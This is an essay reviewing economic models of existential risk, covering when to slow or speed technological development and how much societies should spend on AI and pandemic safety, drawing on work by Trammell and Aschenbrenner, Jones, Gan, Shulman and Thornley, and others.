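Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the launch date, and an attempt to delay it could go wrong. A pause might come too early, drive the work into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. If computing hardware kept improving during the pause, progress might then be dangerously sudden. He also recognises that a campaign for a pause could do some good even if it failed, for example by increasing funding for safety.

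When asked about misuse, he agreed that people might well quote the paper misleadingly and said he had no particular talent for controlling a message. Yet the paper ends with a slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", that is easier to remember than the restrictions on its argument. Policymakers who followed the first half but could not carry out the second would take on the extra danger without the late pause meant to reduce it.

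## Whether faster development lowers total risk

Jones's stopping rule covers only transition risk, such as the danger of building an AI with unknown effects. State risk continues after development stops. For example, as long as countries know how to build nuclear weapons, there is some chance of nuclear war every year. Waiting is therefore dangerous too, and faster development may be safer overall.

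### Moving faster along a fixed path

Trammell and Aschenbrenner first consider pure state risk without any policy. Society passes through a fixed sequence of technology levels, and the hazard depends only on the current level. Cumulative risk is a sum over time, but they rewrite it as a sum over technology levels:

X = ∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA.

The speed of development, Ȧ, is how much technology society gains per year, so society spends 1/Ȧ years at each level. Each level adds risk equal to its hazard multiplied by that time. Faster development shortens the time without changing the hazard, so no level can add more risk than before.

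Suppose a society must pass through three stages before it becomes safe. The table compares spending 40 years at each stage with spending 20.

| Stage | Hazard per year | Risk over 40 years | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.3% | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Third | 0.05% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Chance of survival | | 84% | 91% |

The faster society is more likely to survive, even though it enters the most dangerous stage 20 years earlier. Its people would see the hazard triple sooner and might blame growth, which would have made those years more dangerous.

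If cumulative risk is infinite, a temporary acceleration removes only a finite part of it, so catastrophe remains certain. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make cumulative risk finite. For example, if the hazard is inversely proportional to technology, catastrophe is certain when technology grows by the same amount each year, but not when it grows by the same percentage.

Permanent stagnation has the opposite effect. A society that stopped at the second stage would face a hazard of 0.3 percent every year, so it would have an even chance of lasting 231 years and no chance of lasting forever. Returning to a safer period would not help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard might fall at first, but people would then have to relive the nuclear standoffs and biological dangers of the past century. If such shocks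 kept recurring, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

The argument assumes that all technologies affecting the hazard speed up equally. Governments can often be more selective, for example by supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

### How expected growth tightens precaution

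Without policy, later technology levels are not guaranteed to be safer. If a planner with γ above 1 sets policy, there is reason to expect that they will be, because the planner eventually cuts the hazard fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite. Faster growth then makes the safer years arrive sooner.

Expected growth also makes the planner stricter today, because it raises v. After onset, the hazard at a given technology level is proportional to v^(−β/(β+γ−1)), or v^(−0.8) in the published simulation. Because v is about 73 at onset and cannot exceed 100, even the prospect of extremely fast growth would lower the hazard at that technology level by at most 22 percent.

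The time saved matters more. If the growth rate doubled permanently from 2024, society would spend half as long at each level, so the cumulative hazard would fall by at least half. The chance of long-run survival would rise from about 65 percent to at least 81 percent. If the growth rate halved instead, the chance would be at most 42 percent.

Growth can even be too slow for survival without stopping. If technology grows in proportion to t^k, its yearly growth rate is k/t, which shrinks towards zero. With γ above 1, survival then requires

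k > (β+γ−1)/((β−α)(γ−1)),

which is 5 in the simulation. At k = 5, technology still grows by 1 percent in year 500 and 0.5 percent in year 1,000, but catastrophe is certain.

If γ is below 1, faster growth may bring catastrophe sooner. In the simulation with γ = 0.5, a society that stayed at its 1949 technology would face a hazard of 0.024 percent a year and last about 4,200 years on average. If it kept growing, the average wait for a catastrophe would eventually fall to 200 years.

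### A ten-year leap

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also calculate what would happen in the simulation if technology jumped ten years ahead in 2024. At 2 percent growth, this multiplies the technology level A by e^0.2, or about 1.22. The best policy depends only on current technology and the future, so society continues as it would have from 2034 and avoids the risk of the decade in between.

The hazard starts that decade at about 0.1 percent a year and grows by 2 percent a year. The risk that society avoids is therefore

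0.001 × ∫ e^(0.02t) dt, from t = 0 to 10, = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) = 0.011.

Reducing cumulative risk by 0.011 multiplies the chance of survival by e^0.011, or about 1.011. This raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points, from a starting level of about 65 percent.

The benefit takes a long time to appear. Immediately after the leap, the hazard is 22 percent higher than it would have been. The risk over the next ten years rises from about 1.1 to 1.35 percent, because people live through the more dangerous conditions that would otherwise have come in 2034 to 2044.

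The leap raises the risk of a catastrophe by a given date if the decade after that date would have been more dangerous than the decade skipped. In the simulation, this holds for every date until about 2125. Someone who cares only about the next century would therefore oppose the leap, while someone who cares about survival over all time would welcome it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say in their conference slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

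A temporary boost to technology has a different effect, because society skips no years. If technology were 10 percent higher for one year before onset and then returned to its old path, that year's hazard would rise by 10 percent. After onset, the same boost would lower the hazard by about 2 percent, because the planner would spend part of the extra wealth on safety.

### When safety measures do not speed up

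Faster development can be disastrous if safeguards improve only with the passage of time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as 1/(1+t)² however fast A grows. Here x could represent gradually improving laws and institutions. If A grows as (1+t)^k, cumulative risk is 1/(1−k) for k below 1 and infinite otherwise.

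| Growth exponent, k | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 |

In this example, stagnation is the safest of these paths because protection keeps improving while technology stands still. Parliaments and treaty negotiators may well need the same number of years to respond to a new danger however fast research moves. The case for acceleration is weak if precaution cannot keep up with technology, as may happen in practice.

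### Thorstad's criticism of the earlier model

In drafts from 2019 and 2020, Aschenbrenner used a different hazard function:

δ = δ̄ C^ε H^(−β).

C is the economy's total output of consumption goods, H is its total output of safety goods, and workers and scientists can move between the two sectors. If both outputs double, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(ε−β). When ε is below β, growth lowers the hazard even if the share of people working on safety stays the same. When ε is moderately above β, the hazard can rise at first and then fall as a richer society moves more people into safety. Aschenbrenner found that faster growth during the rise increases risk for a while but improves the chance of long-run survival.

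Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, called this probably the best argument that the present danger is temporary, but objected that it ties risk to consumption. People who think existential risk is high worry mostly about AI and engineered pathogens, and those dangers grow as researchers learn to do new things, even if consumption doesn't rise. Thorstad also pointed out that technology is an input to both sectors of the model, so results about consumption may not apply to technology.

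His other objection was that moving people into safety work may not reduce the danger. With current technology, more workers alone cannot protect against large asteroids, because protection requires a way to deflect them. But a deflection system could also steer asteroids towards Earth, and some of the people most worried about existential risk oppose developing one for that reason.

Thorstad objected that the danger in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's earlier draft came only from consumption. They reply in a footnote that their newer model is robust to his criticism. The newer model answers the objection because technology itself raises the hazard in it.

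The newer model does not fully resolve the worry about safety work, because it still assumes that a low enough x can remove almost all of the danger. This assumption fits a hazardous factory, which a government can close, better than a published recipe for a pathogen, which remains available after the government bans its use. If knowledge creates much of the danger, cutting consumption may reduce it far less than the model assumes.

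### Danger from each new step

To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of development:

δ = δ̄ A^α Ȧ^ζ x^β.

The exponent ζ determines how strongly the yearly hazard depends on the speed of development. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time society spends at each level of technology. Without a policy response, the risk from crossing a given range of technology therefore changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). Faster development lowers risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

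A ζ of 1 means that each experiment carries the same risk whether researchers run it alone or alongside others. Jones's models assume this. A ζ above 1 means that each experiment is riskier when researchers run others alongside it, perhaps because the people who check them have less time for each.

Once active precaution has begun, the planner responds to a higher hazard by lowering x. For a brief acceleration, the threshold for ζ then rises from 1 to

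1 + β/(γ−1),

which is 5 at the simulation's values. The next table shows the effect of briefly doubling the speed of development, with β = 2 and γ = 1.5.

| ζ | Risk of crossing the same range, no response | Risk with the planner's response | Extra cut in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −46% | 13% |
| 1 | 0 | −43% | 24% |
| 2 | +100% | −34% | 43% |

At ζ = 2, doubling the speed of development would quadruple the yearly hazard if the planner did not respond. With the planner's extra precaution, the yearly hazard rises by only about 32 percent, so total risk falls because the time is halved. But this reduction depends on people giving up 43 percent of their consumption during the acceleration.

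A higher γ lowers the threshold, to 3 at γ = 2 and 2 at γ = 3. With a higher γ, the welfare loss from each further cut in consumption grows faster, so the planner makes a smaller extra cut in response to the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if γ ≤ 2 and α ≥ −1, a brief acceleration after onset always lowers risk when survival is feasible.

Before onset, the planner does not respond to a small increase in danger, so the threshold stays at 1. Onset comes around 2049 in the basic simulation, so the more favourable threshold would not apply today.

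The higher threshold also assumes that one safety effort can protect against several experiments at once. Wastewater monitoring can do this because one system can detect an outbreak from any of several laboratories, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. If two experiments run at the same time instead of one after the other, society pays for monitoring in one period rather than two. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their model overstates this saving. Where every experiment needs separate protection, running them together may save nothing, and the case for acceleration is much weaker.

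A longer acceleration also changes the value of the future, and with transition risk it can raise or lower that value. Faster progress brings higher consumption sooner, but it also adds danger that the planner can reduce only by giving up consumption now.

### The safest speed

When a society faces both kinds of risk, slow development prolongs the existing dangers, while fast development may make new steps more dangerous.

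The abstract of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 revision concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes society both richer and safer. According to details of the revision quoted in a commentary in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business publication, faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. This can make the safest growth rate finite, but it remains positive if there is any state risk.

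The growth rate that minimizes total risk could be positive but lower than the present rate. Suppose technology grows by 2 percent a year, existing technology adds a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, and new advances add 0.4 percent a year. If ζ = 2 and policy does not change, the hazard from new advances is proportional to the square of the growth rate.

| Growth rate | Total hazard per year | Time for technology to double | Risk per doubling |
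|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.125% | 139 years | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 69 years | 0.14 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 35 years | 0.17 |
| 4% | 1.7% | 17 years | 0.29 |

The safest rate in this example is 1 percent, half the current rate. If the two hazards were swapped, it would be 4 percent. Deciding whether to speed up or slow down therefore requires an estimate of how much risk comes from each source, which the general result does not provide.

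In the growth model, faster development lowers total risk partly by bringing strict safety policy sooner, so 2PM goes too far in concluding that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure". Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their results are not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies.

Gan's model of AI development includes both kinds of risk and safety research that takes time. In its main scenario, based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. One proposed rule would reserve most computing power for customers and safety research, extending development to 30 months. If safety research achieved nothing, the delay would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would exist for longer. If the research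 worked, the rule would lower the chance by 15 to 71 points, depending on how safety knowledge builds up and carries over to later models.

The timing of a pause matters even if researchers learn nothing from it. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The model in use during that pause is relatively safe, and because computing power keeps growing, the laboratory later passes through the more dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because a more dangerous model is already in use. These results assume that the danger of new steps is proportional to speed (ζ = 1). If ζ were higher, catching up quickly after a pause could be more dangerous than not pausing.

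### Learning about the danger over time

The planner in the growth model knows how dangerous each technology is. In practice, people may learn this only by using a technology or by waiting for its effects to appear. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how a government should regulate a firm when both kinds of learning matter and nobody can reverse an expansion.

Waiting can be valuable if it reveals whether a technology is harmful. Suppose a new technology has an 80 percent chance of bringing society 10 units of benefit a year and a 20 percent chance of causing 30 units of harm a year. Launching it immediately brings an expected 2 units a year, or 20 over ten years. If one year of waiting would reveal which case is true, society could launch the technology only if it were beneficial and expect 72 units over the remaining nine years.

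If a firm receives the full benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm, it expects 74 units from launching immediately and 72 from waiting, so it launches too early.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm can expand the technology in each period. The government sets the cap to match the path it would choose if it controlled the technology, given what it knows, and updates the cap as new information arrives. In the example, the cap would be zero in the first year and would rise only if the technology proved beneficial.

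The adaptive speed limit provably guarantees the best worst-case result, whatever the firm privately learns and however strongly it favours expansion within the range considered. The firm is always at least as eager to expand as the government, so if it chooses to stay below the cap, it has probably learned something discouraging or sees value in waiting, and the government would want it to hold back too. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the government would still want to follow later.

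Koh and Sanguanmoo note that the model can also include safety work that gradually makes a harmful technology beneficial. Waiting then gives people time to fix the danger as well as to learn about it. If the harm is harder to fix once the technology is widespread, society has more reason to expand its use slowly.

Their argument supports limits on a particular technology more than a slowdown of all development. In their model, a society that leaves the technology unused misses out on the benefits but faces no other danger while it waits. If the technology could reduce an existing risk, as a new vaccine might, delay would also prolong that risk, and the best speed limit would be higher.

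## How much precaution is due now

In the published simulation, no sacrifice is due yet. Per unit of proportional sacrifice, the first sacrifice in 2024 would bring a gain of only about 0.15 and a loss of 0.33. This result depends on β, the exponent for how effectively sacrifice lowers the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set β to 2 for the illustration, but in an appendix they use published costs to estimate that it is above 86.

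### An estimate from published costs

The costs come from Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which describes a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They put the risk of catastrophe in that decade at 1.85 percent and expect the package to lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points.

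Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn these figures into a value of β in three steps:

1. The risk falls to at most 1.75 percent, or 0.946 of its original level.
2. World consumption is about $72.5 trillion a year. With 2 percent growth and a 5 percent interest rate, ten years of it are worth about $626 trillion today. Spending $400 billion leaves 0.99936 of that.
3. In the model, the hazard is proportional to x^β, so β is at least log(0.946)/log(0.99936), or about 87.

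If the value of the future stays the same, the gain from the first sacrifice in 2024 rises from 0.15 to about 6.5, roughly 20 times the cost. Precaution would be long overdue, since even in 1949 the gain from the first sacrifice would have been about 1.5 times its cost.

At β = 87, the planner in 2024 would give up only about 3.5 percent of consumption, which would remove about 95 percent of the hazard.

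### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion about 2024. The first sacrifice is worthwhile if β exceeds about 4.4, which would require the $400 billion package to lower the decade's risk by only 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume.

That leaves a wide margin, but the assumed reduction is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley say they don't have space to defend it fully. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit our present evidence, and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which would put β near 490.

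The 1.85 percent also covers more than existential catastrophe, since it is the risk of an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It combines Toby Ord's estimates for the next century of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Ord thinks humanity would almost certainly recover from a nuclear war, and puts the existential risk from one at 0.1 percent. Using that figure lowers the risk per decade to about 1.4 percent. If only half of the 0.1-point reduction applied to existential risk, β would be about 59.

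The package is also a poor match for the risks. About 94 percent of its itemised cost goes to biological threats and only about 3 percent to AI, which accounts for most of the existential risk in Ord's figures. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of what a large programme of AI safety research would achieve.

A β that stays constant as spending grows is harder to defend than a high β for the first few billion dollars. The evidence concerns a sacrifice of 0.064 percent of consumption, but the planner at β = 87 gives up more than 50 times as much. A sensible government would fund the best measures first, so later ones would probably achieve less. Returns must diminish at some point, because if every dollar worked as well as those in the first $400 billion, a sacrifice of about 1.2 percent would remove the entire hazard.

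Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the estimate can't show whether β is constant, but they say it proves diminishing returns over some range even if it is wrong by three orders of magnitude. That overstates the margin, because the argument fails if the true reduction is more than about 85 times smaller than the estimate.

Whether a society should begin spending on safety depends only on how well the first measures work. The long-run results depend on how well safety spending works after a society has already given up a great deal, and the $400 billion package provides no evidence about that.

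### A test that counts only Americans

Shulman and Thornley also ask whether the United States should pay for the whole package itself. Their test ignores everyone abroad:

- A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people gives each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying.
- Lowering the risk by 0.1 points therefore saves about 181,500 of 330 million American lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
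- Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the $400 billion cost, and about 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. With the cautious figures, the benefit exceeds the cost by much less, and it falls below the cost if the package lowers the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

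### Jones on spending against AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In his model, AI brings a single chance of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. Until then, people can spend a share s of their income each year to lower that chance. The best share satisfies

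s/(1 − s) = η × δ × Ṽ,

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk that remains, and Ṽ is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million and Americans consume about $56,000 each, so Ṽ is about 180. With a risk of 1 percent and an η of 0.01, the right side is 0.018, which suggests spending about 1.8 percent of GDP.

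For his main results, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He also sets risk aversion to 2 and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

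| Change from the main case | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as much as the present one | 29.5% |

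Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the uncertain values drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. In the main case, either a risk of 0.1 percent or spending that is one-fifth as effective would alone make zero the best share. When one future generation counts, the best share is at least 1 percent in 84 percent of the simulations.

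The published shares appear much too high, because the March 2025 draft counts the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. In the main case, spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points. After Jones's allowance for ageing and discounting, the lives at stake are worth about 122 years of consumption per person, so the reduction is worth only about 0.3 years. The first dollar spent returns more than the average dollar, but still only about 42 cents.

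If the cost counts in every year, the best amount to spend is zero in the main case and in every other row of the table except the last, where it is about 2.7 percent of GDP. Some spending is justified in only about 15 percent of the simulations.

This correction weakens the claim that almost any reasonable assumptions support spending 1 percent of GDP, but the case remains strong under some of them. With Jones's other values unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At a 5 percent risk, the best amount to spend is about 8 percent of GDP a year.

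The effectiveness of spending matters just as much. Jones's main case implies that $400 billion, about 1.4 percent of annual American GDP, would remove about 0.5 percent of the risk. Shulman and Thornley expect the same spending to remove at least 5.4 percent. With their figure in Jones's model, the first dollar returns more than four dollars, even if the risk is only 1 percent and future people don't count.

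Jones took the idea for the paper from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He acknowledges there is little reason to think this response was optimal, but it shows that people will accept large losses when a danger is visible and immediate.

### What the world spends

Actual spending is far below most of these amounts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner still cite Ord's estimate of the total for 2020, about $100 million a year. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost up to $40 billion a year, 400 times as much. Even if explicit spending has grown a hundredfold since 2020, it covers only a quarter of that $40 billion. The planner with β = 87 would give up about $2.5 trillion a year.

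More recent figures cover only parts of the total, and some are for proposed rather than actual spending. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in AI safety grants from the US National Science Foundation in 2023. The Biden administration's 2023 budget requested $88.2 billion over five years for defence against biological threats, though much of that money would also have served against ordinary pandemics.

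AI companies also give up computing power for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) reports that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research over four years. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The 5 percent safety share in Gan's own models is an assumption, not a measurement.

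The April 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* concludes that current efforts are insufficient. That is probably right given the size of the gap, even though Ord's figure leaves out regulation.

### When nobody knows how well safety research works

A planner can fund safety research without knowing how productive it is, but that uncertainty prevents them from promising a particular level of safety by a particular date. Gan works out the consequences for two promises that proposals to slow AI development often combine. The first is to cap the monthly hazard, and the second is to meet a deadline for each new level of AI capability, so that a rival doesn't overtake the leading laboratory.

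In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. Without any safety research, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. The cap is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 0.016 each. Safety knowledge must therefore cut the hazard by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings.

If research is as productive as the scenario assumes and uses all the available computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole task then takes at least 17.2 months. If research is less productive, it takes proportionally longer, and below

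17.2/30 = 0.57

of the assumed productivity, it no longer fits into 30 months. No policy can then keep both promises. A regulator who can rule out only productivities below 0.5 would have to raise the cap to about 0.08 a month or allow at least 16.4 months of delay. A regulator who can't rule out any productivity, however low, can't guarantee both promises at any cap below the final model's unprotected hazard.

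The 0.57 is a minimum because it leaves no computing power for development. Gan describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69. The laboratory spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of the available computing power instead of half, and safety research can use the rest.

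At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it in the first two years. If research is as productive as assumed, a version with 7.5 months of initial research lowers the five-year loss to 4.1 percent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore allow the same promises to be kept with smaller losses to customers.

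These numbers depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments and on Gan's way of fitting them, in which a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. They also depend on early lessons still applying to much more capable models. If half of that knowledge becomes useless by the end, the policy works only if research is more productive than in the scenario, so a pause to learn first would be a weak basis for a guarantee.

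Gan also asks whether the extra computing power should come from customers or from capability research. If customers can use the computing power that development releases when it ends, delay is a large sacrifice for them, and taking the power from them at the start is a smaller one. If they can't, development should be slowed as well. In the main scenario, customers can lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without any delay by giving up 11.5 percent of their services during the development period.

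### There is no planner

All of these calculations assume a single decision-maker. Carl Shulman, Thornley's co-author, objected to Aschenbrenner's early growth model because this assumption removes nearly all of the problem. A planner for the whole world would never build nuclear weapons to use against part of it, and would have prepared for Covid-19 after earlier coronavirus outbreaks. Shulman concludes that the world neglects these risks mainly because states compete, and that people's willingness to give up consumption matters much less.

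The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the politician and economist Andrew Leigh, bases part of its argument on free-riding. It describes survival as a global public good, since every country benefits when one pays for safer laboratories. People not yet born benefit too, but they can't vote or pay. Leigh adds that companies profit from new capabilities, while much of the benefit of their safety work goes to others, including rivals.

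We can use the growth model to estimate how much free-riding matters. Suppose people everywhere are equally well off. A country with 5 percent of world consumption that acts alone bears the full cost of its sacrifice but lowers the hazard only 5 percent as much as the whole world would by joining in. At β = 87, the first sacrifice is worth 20 times its cost when the whole world takes part, so this country just breaks even. Smaller countries would sacrifice nothing. The United States, with about a quarter of world consumption, would gain about five times the cost of its first sacrifice. Free-riding alone therefore can't explain why a country that large spends so little.

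Shulman's point about rivalry also applies to spending that creates danger. Suppose two states can each develop a weapon that adds 1 percent to the risk of extinction, and that a state without the weapon would lose a tenth of the value of its future to a rival that has it. Each state builds the weapon whatever the other does. Both end up with an extra 2 percent risk and no advantage, although both would have preferred that neither build it.

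Wealth makes the planner in the growth model more cautious, but it doesn't help rivals, who can lose the future through defeat as well as extinction. If the future becomes twice as valuable, extinction and defeat both become twice as bad. Patience may not help either. Shulman notes that some scientists argued for a preventive war while only the United States had nuclear weapons, because they feared a totalitarian future.

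Impatience and carelessness may still matter more than rivalry for some dangers. A company can tolerate mistakes in a biology laboratory for the sake of profit even without a military rival. One reply to Shulman is that a country would raise its spending far more if it gave full weight to its own future generations than if it cared equally about foreigners. That is plausible for safety spending, but it doesn't answer the example of the two states, where the problem is each state's spending on weapons.

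Readers of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, raised the same worry about competing states. Trammell, who had supervised the work, suggested comparing the benefits of faster growth with the benefits of moving from country-by-country safety spending to a worldwide optimum. His later paper with Aschenbrenner still assumes a single planner. Gan models one laboratory that obeys the rules, with a fixed deadline in place of a rival.

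Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result that faster development lowers total risk. They cite Shulman and Thornley's evidence that present policy is far from optimal, even at ordinary discount rates. In their framework, slower development is safer only if the policy failure is severe and lasting. An arms race could be both, since each side would spend part of its new wealth on the weapons the other fears.

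When rivalry causes the danger, an agreement may achieve more than a larger safety budget. The two states in the example could remove the whole extra risk by agreeing not to build the weapon, and they would need to spend only on checking that both comply. Shulman expects cooperation among people alive today to bring nearly all the benefits of safety, because the threat to their own lives already justifies a great deal of precaution.
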